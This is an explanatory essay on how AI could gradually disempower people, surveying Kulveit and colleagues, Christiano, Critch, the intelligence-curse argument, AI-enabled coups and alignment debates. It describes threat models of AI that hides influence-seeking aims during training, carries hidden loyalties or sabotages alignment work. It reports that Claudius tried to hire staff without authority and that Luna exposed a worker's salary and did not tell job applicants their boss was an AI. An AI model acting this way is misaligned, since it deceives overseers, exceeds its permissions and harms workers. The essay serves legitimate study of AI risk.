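Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in his history of European states that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states suggest what can happen when the dependence weakens, since they live mainly on income such as oil revenue and rely little on taxes.

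AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they would have less reason to invest in their citizens' skills. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Human officials use discretion when they apply a rule, for example by excusing someone who missed a deadline because she was in hospital. AI systems might apply the rules, draft new ones and advise the judges, until the law was so complicated that citizens needed AI to read it.

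Governments have strong incentives to go along with this. A state that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and AI administrators can work around the clock. AI officials also appeal to rulers because they don't take bribes or build a power base of their own, as long as somebody controls them.

Relative disempowerment might bring low crime, good public services and elections held on schedule. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law requires. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk. Citizens would struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

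Tilly's account gives this part of the argument more historical support than the others, but it doesn't show which kind of dependence protects citizens. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter much. He alludes to the American politician Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks the ability to rebel or to stop working matters more, so redesigning the tax system would do little to protect citizens once AI could replace both workers and police.

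### Why one system might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence of one of these systems on another can work against human values as easily as for them. People usually expect the systems to check one another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and they could use AI to oppose them more effectively.

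A remedy in one system can also shift the burden to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People regain their spending power, but the state no longer relies on their taxes, so a government that ignores them has less to lose and can threaten to cut their payments. Their economic security then depends on the state continuing to serve their interests, just as it needs them less as soldiers and officials.

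The same happens with culture. If people ask the government to restrict manipulative AI content, they give it power over what voters see. If they instead give voters more direct power over the government, policy becomes more exposed to any effect AI-driven culture has had on voters' opinions.

Kulveit and colleagues add that similar incentives operate in all three systems at once, so people can't safely rely on any one of them to repair the others. Companies want fewer rules, states compete to develop AI, and some people in love with an AI companion try to reduce the stigma of such relationships.

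The tobacco case can also support a more hopeful conclusion. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and raised cigarette taxes, and smoking fell. Influence that is neutral towards human values can also carry corrections. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the people who won those restrictions had labour and money that companies and politicians needed, which people would lose under gradual disempowerment. If so, timing matters a great deal, because people could still correct the economy through the state as long as they tried before they lost that leverage. The paper gives good reasons why the systems might fail to correct one another, but not enough to conclude that they will.

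### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of this argument appeared earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted to replace the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He began by arguing that machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, works by trial and error and so is best at goals that somebody can measure quickly. For example, it can find out what gets Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

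Christiano argued that as AI grows more powerful, society will get more of what it can measure and less of what people meant. Police forces, for example, will reduce reported crime, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors will own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For a while people will notice such problems and choose better measures, but in time that job will also become too complex for them. He expected no single moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

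A second part of Christiano's story concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, so developers could select it without realising what it seeks. These systems would be useful and look harmless until society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders keep their formal authority but issue an order that nobody carries out. He warned that once such systems outthought people, any defence against them would have to rely on AI. Anthropic's automated monitors already rely on AI in this way.

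Christiano described what would happen if developers failed to make AI do what its operators intend. Andrew Critch (2021) put more of the blame on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He pointed out that some processes reach the same result no matter who carries out the steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and someone who stops to look in a shop window will catch up. Persuading one person not to go can be harder than changing the whole group's plan.

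Critch thinks competition between companies can erode human influence without anyone seizing power. In his main story, companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that refuse fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and other basic industries begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone understands what is happening, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down.

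He then changes the details but reaches the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand better reports, but strict countries fall behind and loosen their rules. This suggests that fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

It is less clear whether obedient AI could produce this result in the production web. Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productive business practices. The AI therefore doesn't seem to do what shareholders want, since they wouldn't want their companies to become useless to them. A defender could say that each board tells its AI to stop consulting the board because rival boards have done the same. The AI would then obey every instruction while the boards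 lost control, even though each would have preferred a general agreement to slow down.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra named the end of such a process the "obsolescence regime". *What we're doing here*, the first post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Cotra emphasizes decisions, while Critch's story is mostly about production. A country could keep its human ministers, judges and chief executives and still be in this regime if they all relied on AI for every important decision.

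Kulveit and colleagues took the idea of a slow decline from Christiano and the idea of competitive pressure from Critch. They also explained why institutions had served people in the first place, and extended the argument from companies to culture and states.

### When AI does what its users want

Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario, the one to expect unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, developers have to make AI do what its users and developers want and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, which follows even if they succeed, people have to stay in control of a world where AI is better than they are at essentially everything, by a growing margin. He knows of no good plan for the second phase, and Kulveit and colleagues also say nobody has a concrete and plausible one.

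Mowshowitz adds a seventh claim to the paper's six, that owners will increasingly stop controlling their AI systems directly because systems that act on their own are more efficient. He explains this in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that humans will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz argues that an owner who insists on approving decisions will lose to one who tells the AI to make as much money as possible and leaves it alone. For this to happen, the AI only has to carry out a broad directive well; it doesn't have to misunderstand anyone, rebel or conspire with other AI systems.

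This shows how people could lose control to AI that obeys them, but not that they will by default. That would require competition so fierce that nobody could keep people involved and survive. Real competition is often looser. Profitable firms put up with bad managers for years, and many countries have banned child labour even though it is cheap. Mowshowitz would answer that such bans depend on coordination, and that stopping people everywhere from using better AI would be far harder than pausing its development, which the world has not managed either. That is a reasonable objection to a general ban on delegation, but rules that keep people in charge of particular decisions, as company law already does for some board decisions, would need much less coordination.

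Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" may not mean slow. Benjamin Todd, summarizing the paper, suggested that the process could take five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner than that. At the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters and governments would have several elections and a generation of experience in which to respond, so part of the disagreement between the two views is about speed.

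### From lost influence to extinction

The step from disempowerment to extinction or something similar has the least support of any in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They argue briefly that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that people need substantial resources to flourish. Critch's story ends with companies using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of which their machines need. Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long.

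People who have lost only relative influence are still well off, so it would take some further cause to disempower them absolutely. The main cause the paper proposes is competition for scarce resources. But economic growth would make people cheaper to support. If output grew a hundredfold, keeping everyone at today's average level of consumption would take about 1% of it, and even a government with little concern for its citizens could afford that.

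Land is a harder case because growth doesn't create more of it. If AI-run businesses wanted farmland for power stations and data centres, food prices could rise beyond what many people could pay. People who owned land would gain from the higher prices, as long as they could enforce their ownership. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, consider the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property. Extinction therefore requires a breakdown of property rights as well as a loss of influence, and no remaining government or AI system acting to keep people fed.

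A shortage of food or oxygen is hard to reconcile with AI that does what its users want, because users want enough of both. Pollution partly shows how it could still happen, since everyone can want clean air while their separate decisions make it dirty. AI systems working for rival firms could do such damage faster. But as the shortage got worse, people and the systems acting for them would have a stronger reason to agree to stop the damage.

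Competition might instead eliminate every organisation that spends anything on people. For that to happen, a cost of 1% or less would have to determine which organisations survive, and neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Mowshowitz shows that it would. Mowshowitz also cites what has happened to less capable groups and species. Humans have wiped out other species without meaning to, but none of those species had built humans or given them instructions.

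The available probabilities are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but put extinction at ten to twenty years, because robots are difficult to build.

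It helps to separate a permanent loss of influence from extinction, because the first would be an existential catastrophe by Kulveit and colleagues' definition even if everyone lived comfortably. The claim that the loss would be permanent also has better support than the claim that it would end in extinction. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the delegation.

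The first of these obstacles doesn't depend on the AI's goals. The chair firm can take back its invoicing after a bad month only if someone there still knows how to collect payment, and firms that expect AI to do the work have little reason to keep such people.

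## The view that a few people will hold the directives

Kulveit and colleagues expect even owners and rulers to lose their influence eventually, but other writers expect a small number of people to keep theirs. On this view, AI systems do as they are told, but only company owners, heads of government and a few others can give them instructions that matter. Drago and Laine (2025) make the economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do people's work, states and companies will lose their reason to invest in people. A separate argument is that leaders today depend on staff who can refuse an order, whereas AI staff might not refuse.

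### From the bottom of the firm to the top

Drago and Laine start with large office-based firms, which they picture as pyramids with many junior employees and a few senior ones. Such a firm has to hire every year because junior people leave or are promoted, so it can shrink without dismissing anyone by recruiting fewer graduates. They expect AI to enter firms this way. As the systems improve, entry-level hiring stops, and a recession or a bad quarter prompts managers to lay off the remaining junior staff. Middle managers go next, until only the top executives are left, directing a large number of AI agents. In the last stage, which they call their most speculative, the boards of a few firms decide that AI runs the company better than its executives do and dismiss them too.

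To explain why firms would do this, they imagine a system released in 2030 that does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. A chief executive who likes her junior staff could keep them, but she would be competing with firms that had replaced theirs. The pair accept that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process, and that senior people will keep their jobs longer in industries that depend on prestige or personal relationships. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such barriers to last for decades, so the two pairs disagree mostly about timing.

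The people who decide which workers AI replaces are the last to be replaced themselves. For at least some years, a few executives with hardly any employees could command more working capacity than any management has had before.

Drago and Laine then argue that AI would make it easier to turn capital into talent. By capital they mean things such as factories, data centres and software, along with the money that pays for them. Rich investors today find it hard to turn money into talent because they often can't tell who is good in a field they don't know. Money also may not attract the best people, such as a mathematician who cares only about problems that no investor wants solved. AI would remove these difficulties, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could copy the best system and set it to work on anything. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without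 looking for a single founder. People with ability but no money would lose their usual route to influence.

Some writers conclude that whoever has capital when AI begins to replace labour could keep the advantage permanently. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes large past reductions in it to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. The argument gives some reason to think that people who own nothing would find it hard to become wealthy. It gives less reason to think that the same owners would stay the wealthiest, since they would still compete with one another, and fast growth has ruined established owners before.

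### Why anyone invests in other people

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power through votes or revolt. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect states to invest less in their citizens once AI profits replace wages as the main source of revenue.

One objection is that some jobs will always go to humans because customers prefer them, as most parents do for teachers. The two writers reply that parents may well still want human teachers, but the state would have no incentive to pay for schools, and parents without wages couldn't pay either.

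If other states came to rely on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

That sign tracks only the first of their two reasons. People who bring the treasury little can still vote. They answer that states compete, and a country that taxes its AI companies to support everyone may fall behind one that doesn't. They support this with examples of technology changing who holds power. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. When iron made it possible to arm much of the population, massed infantry replaced the elite and power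 spread. Such cases make it plausible that institutions follow incentives over centuries, but they provide very little evidence about whether an established democracy would do so within a few elections.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Suppose the chair firm's cheaper steel cracks, and the owner wants to ship the chairs anyway. If she tells her staff to do it, a welder can refuse, resign, warn the customer or call a newspaper. Knowing this, she may never give the order. If agents and robots made and shipped the chairs, she would only have to type the order, because she would not need workers to carry it out.

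In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) calls such checks implicit guardrails, because they come from the people inside an institution rather than from a constitution. He lists about thirty. For example, conspiracies become harder to keep secret as they grow. Tyrants choose helpers for loyalty, and the most able people often refuse to serve them, so tyrants get less capable help. A committee that oversees a powerful project depends on people further down to carry out its decisions and to report when someone ignores them. In a fully automated organisation, the helpers could be both loyal and brilliant, and the committee might never hear that anything was wrong.

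Fisher's examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer he says refused to launch nuclear weapons in 1983. Petrov's job was to report warnings of an attack, and he reported a satellite alarm as false when he could have passed it up the chain as real. The case is still a good argument for keeping people in such posts, but it is weak evidence about whether people would refuse orders, because Petrov doubted a machine rather than defying a commander.

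South Korea is a better test. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Won (2025) recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. The lawmakers voted to end martial law anyway, and it was over within six hours. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, an essay on a constitutional law blog, reports that soldiers and police carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none.

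Refusal was far from universal. The court also removed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for sending hundreds of officers to support the declaration, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Newsday adds that the court found he clearly knew the orders were unlawful. The soldiers' reluctance did not decide the outcome alone, since lawmakers also reached the chamber and crowds protested. In 1952, a South Korean president who also relied on human soldiers ignored a similar vote. Human staff therefore make refusal possible without making it likely, and much depends on what they believe they owe to the law. But Yoon couldn't know in advance how many would obey. Cho also faces charges that can carry life imprisonment or death, which gives the next police chief a reason to hesitate that an AI system wouldn't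 have.

Staff can also obstruct orders that are lawful and sensible. An official may delay a reform she dislikes, or a police officer may overlook a friend's offence. An elected government with obedient AI staff might carry out its promises better than one without. Losing human staff who can refuse orders matters most when a leader is trying to escape the voters or the courts.

People who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could remove that need. A leader could replace officials or soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone involved in building a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which would then be present in every agency that used it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. Fisher points out that some AI companies already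 restrict which staff can use their newest systems, for security reasons, so employees might not find it odd to be shut out.

These arguments rest on reasoning about institutions, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The route through loyal staff requires armed forces or ministries that can function almost without people, which no large country has. Sole access requires a lead that would be hard to keep if openly available models stay only months behind the best ones. Hidden loyalties depend least on further automation of the state, but they would have to go undetected in testing by everyone who bought the system.

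Developers could also build refusal into AI, and current chatbots already turn down many requests. This check would differ from soldiers' refusal because copies of one model will probably all judge an order the same way, whereas soldiers each judge it for themselves. Whoever controls the model's training can also change what it refuses, and can do so faster than a general could change what an army refuses.

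### What oil-rich states show

The economic argument relies on a comparison with oil-funded rentier states. Rentier-state theory holds that these states have less need to bargain with their citizens because they have less need to tax them. Ross (2001) tested this statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals showed a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not.

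Ross examined three explanations. Governments with oil money may keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces demands for democracy. They may spend the money on security forces. Or growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes and promote democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil was the cause of authoritarian rule. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can lead researchers to attribute the effects of those other differences to oil. Authoritarian rule may also cause dependence on oil, since a government that scares off other industries will end up relying on it. They therefore assembled data for 1800 to 2006 and used models that in effect compare each country with its own past. If oil favours authoritarian rule, a country should have become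 more authoritarian as its dependence on oil grew. They found no such systematic tendency.

Andersen and Ross replied that treating the long period as a whole hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, the data for the later years again showed oil wealth holding back moves to democracy.

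The claim that remains after this exchange is narrower than the original. It is that oil helps existing autocracies last once their governments control the revenue. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, a working paper by Caselli and Tesei (2011), also supports this narrower claim. It found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies, while some autocracies became harsher. A study that Drago and Laine themselves cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. The curse is supposed to affect both China and the United States, but this evidence gives more cause for worry about China.

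Autocracies also differ from one another. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

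Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that threat. They may be right, but then where a government gets its revenue matters less than whether its police and soldiers are people, and the case for the intelligence curse depends on Fisher's argument. Oman also shows that a state can look after people's health and still give them little say.

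### Norway, and how far AI resembles oil

Norway is the standard counterexample. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norway remains a democracy. But before it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and an attentive press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, thinks it is hard to tell how far other countries could copy it. The example is encouraging for countries that already have such institutions, but it doesn't test the situation Drago and Laine fear, because about 70% of Norway's revenue comes from sources other than oil and its citizens still do most of the country's work, including in its army and courts.

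AI resembles oil in that developing it takes an enormous investment, a few companies and states control the best systems, and it can earn a lot of money with few employees. But AI could be worse for citizens, because it might replace teachers and soldiers, which oil doesn't do. A state that gets its money from AI may also have less reason to educate its people than an oil state, whose oil will eventually run out.

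AI differs from oil in two ways that favour citizens, both to do with who gets the money. Oil earns more than it costs to extract because it is scarce. If many companies can offer similar AI, competition will drive the price down and much of the gain will go to whoever uses it. An oil state can also sell to foreigners, so it doesn't need its own people as customers. AI companies sell largely to other businesses, many of which need households with an income to buy what they sell. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade mainly among themselves, much as in Critch's production web, but the present economy is far from that.

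A government also doesn't automatically receive the profits from AI. Irwin and colleagues explain that multinational companies can move the ownership of digital assets to countries with low taxes, which nobody can do with an oil field. If companies keep the profits, AI looks more like oil before the nationalisations of the 1970s. The government would still depend on taxing people's wages and spending, and the companies would hold the power that people were worried about.

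### Governments that hand decisions to AI

For a few people to rule through AI, officials' decisions would have to pass to machines that those people control. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would rid government contracts of corruption. Diella had previously been an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents on the government's website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step.

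The title is therefore weak evidence of who has real authority. That depends on whether officials can overturn Diella's choice of bidder, how often they do, and who sets the criteria. An AI system doesn't take bribes, but it also won't tell a journalist that someone adjusted the criteria to favor a friend, as a human official might. In the same year, the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, which formally leaves decisions with ministers.

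Simpler software has had more power. In the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, a program using simple arithmetic, not AI, averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and issued debts based on the difference. The government had removed most of the checks that staff used to do, and hundreds of thousands of recipients were left to show that the program was wrong. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Ministers and senior officials had kept their authority over the program while it decided individual cases. This was a small-scale version of the arrangement this view predicts, and the courts were able to end it.

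Since 2017, German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where a legal provision permits them and an official would have had no discretion.

### From a few to none

This view starts from the same place as gradual disempowerment but differs on what happens to the people at the top. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the owner of the chair firm ends up as powerless as her employees, whereas in Drago and Laine's she gains the power they lose, provided she owns enough. The two processes could look identical from outside for some years, but one could tell them apart by whether the heads of highly automated organisations can still change course. If the owner orders her agents to start making school chairs again and they do it despite having advised against it, she still has real authority.

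A leader who controls what AI is told to do might not keep that control. Drago and Laine describe boards that dismiss their executives because AI manages better, and the boards could be replaced for the same reason. They expect the powerful actors in such an economy to be under human control "at least for a while", which leaves open whether that control lasts. A leader who replaces everyone who might refuse an order also loses the people who might have warned her that the AI was misleading her. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the means to do so and can't easily use people to keep it in check, so any system with aims of its own would have an easy opportunity to take power for itself.

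How fast the few would lose control depends partly on how many there are. Rival firms or states would push one another to delegate more and check less. A single ruler without rivals would face no such pressure and could take time over every decision, though nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Human control may therefore last longest under a single ruler, the outcome that leaves everyone else with the least influence.

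Fisher counts mortality among his guardrails, because until now every powerful person has had to pass power on. He warns that an AI faithful to one person's values could go on enforcing them forever, even after that person died. The AI would still be obeying a human directive, but one that no living person could change.

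## The view that it depends on whether AI does what it is told

Some researchers think that whether people keep control depends mostly on alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people tell them, and much less on how much work people hand over. People can ask aligned systems for help in keeping their influence. If the systems aren't aligned, people may lose control suddenly, before any slow decline is complete. These researchers think this risk matters more than cases such as an AI that goes on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, which is still doing what somebody told it to do.

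### What faithful advisers could do

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, replying to Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI is well aligned, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

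One of his reasons is that powerful people would get a warning. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask a truthful AI where their current plans lead, and he expects them to want to know. The owner of the chair firm could ask her agent the same question before she stopped reading its plans. If the agent served her, it would tell her that in two years she would no longer be able to judge those plans.

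AI could also act for people who can't keep up. Mowshowitz argues that an owner who insists on approving decisions will lose to one who leaves the AI alone. Davidson replies that an owner can let her AI make as much money as possible without any supervision and still own the proceeds. Competition gives her a reason to stop supervising the AI, but not to let it keep the money. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the revenue to people. He thinks giving each citizen an AI that represents her political interests would similarly fix many problems of political oversight.

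Finally, AI could help rivals agree. Few people would have to take part, because a handful of states and companies lead in AI. These leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. If the problem developed gradually, they would also have time to understand it and respond, with the help of better AI than anyone has today.

Davidson doesn't think handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge of a world run by far more capable AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If the AI is aligned, people might get more of what they want by leaving more decisions to it. But this argument is about outcomes, and people may get good outcomes without having any part in choosing them.

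His argument works best for people who already have power. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power without misalignment, but grants that most other people might. AI advisers that serve their users faithfully would help a president escape her voters' control just as effectively as they would help the voters.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that personal AI representatives would help people only a little, because companies and states will have better ones. He and his co-authors had recommended such representatives, as has the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but the company's lawyers are human, so she might outwit them. If her cheap AI model faces the company's most expensive one, Kulveit expects hers to lose.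 The company's agents can also share information and work towards one aim, whereas the agents of a million citizens serve people who want different things.

In *Project Deal*, a small experiment Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the 69 participants had $100 each, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and for how much. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't realise they were losing out. The stakes were low and the participants were colleagues, but the result is a problem for the argument from advisers, because the weaker agents may have served their users as faithfully as they could. A person can lose out through an honest adviser without being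 warned, because the adviser doesn't detect that the other side is negotiating better.

One reader of Kulveit's post proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, in a legislature as large as the population. Kulveit's own answer is a state that aims to empower its citizens. Either way, the AI advisers depend on a government that wants people to have them, so they can't be the only check on that government.

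### Losing control before the decline finishes

The other half of the view concerns AI that doesn't do what people want. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why this need not involve hostility. More resources, more freedom of action and nobody switching it off may help a system reach whatever goal it has, so a capable system might seek these things even if its developers never intended it to. Whether it does depends on the system and the constraints people place on it, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim that every capable AI will seek power.

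An AI takeover could end human control within months or even days. Mowshowitz, who treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline, also warns that things could go wrong earlier and faster if developers fail to align a superintelligent system on the first attempt. Davidson thinks people should work on the danger of takeover first. By the time a takeover is visible, it may be too late to resist, and the AI would be actively working against anyone who tried.

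He also doubts that the world can stay for long in the state that gradual disempowerment seems to need, where AI is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to protect people's interests. During that time, companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and their successors would be better aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, people would face the danger of an abrupt takeover instead. But this reasoning assumes that companies ask for AI that serves people's long-term interests, and they may instead ask for AI that customers like.

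Davidson describes that possibility when he tries to make the best case for the paper he is criticising. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so the companies sell it. People who want a truthful adviser can still buy one, but others take its warnings as an attack on their status. A growing share of the economy goes to projects that AI systems pursue for reasons of their own, and people adopt beliefs that make this seem fine. Davidson calls the scenario plausible enough to consider, though he isn't convinced by it. It weakens his earlier point about warnings, because a truthful adviser can't help someone who has chosen a flattering one.

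The abrupt forecast has gaps too. Sienicki and Sienicki split the route to catastrophe into steps: an AI system does something dangerous, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop it fail, and people can neither preserve nor rebuild what they need. Evidence for one step doesn't support the others. For example, a test in which an agent breaks a rule is no evidence that people couldn't stop it.

The slow and abrupt routes are connected. An AI system that only drafts letters for the chair firm can do little harm if it turns out to have aims of its own. A system that pays suppliers and runs the machines in ten thousand firms could do a great deal of harm, and its owners would find it costly to switch off. One of Kulveit and colleagues wrote in a discussion of their paper that much of the reason to be interested in gradual disempowerment is that it makes a takeover more likely. If that is right,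 limiting what people delegate reduces both dangers, whichever would come first.

### Why directives are harder to follow than tasks

An AI that tries to obey can still fail, and it has more chances to fail with a directive than with a task. A request for a letter to a late payer is specific enough to rule out most mistakes, but "Make this firm profitable" leaves the AI to guess what the owner would have said about hundreds of situations she never thought of. An early misjudgement can shape months of later decisions before it shows up in the accounts.

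Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have given Claude a directive of this kind. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the instructions for the first phase in 2025. The companies told Claude that it owned a vending machine in Anthropic's office and should generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They also told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that it shouldn't order much more than the machine and storeroom could hold. The agent, which the experimenters called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling cubes of tungsten metal well below cost.

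Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius had newer models and better tools, including customer records and a constant view of what it had paid for its stock. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But employees kept finding situations that its instructions didn't settle. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until another employee explained that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone, but when somebody reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that informant as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

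Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, which on its own would have looked like success. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the business the full price of an item rather than part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many.

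The experimenters helped the business most by making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Claudius also had no means of paying, so a person checked every purchase. The business therefore did better partly because people took back some of the discretion that the original directive had left to Claudius. This is useful to anyone running such an agent, but it makes the second phase weaker evidence about agents that are given only a goal.

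Andon Labs went further in 2026 by having a Claude-based agent called Luna run a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped with the lease and permits, that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, and that it didn't tell applicants at first that their only boss would be an AI.

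The shop was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites a New York Times report. Rent would account for $30,000 of that if the shop pays its own. Luna, the AI running the shop, had approved every request for time off, including some that left no staff and forced the shop to close. Employees came late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It also posted one worker's salary in a channel her colleagues could read. Kaia Rivera, who works there, said she has to "boss the boss". Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, concluded that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

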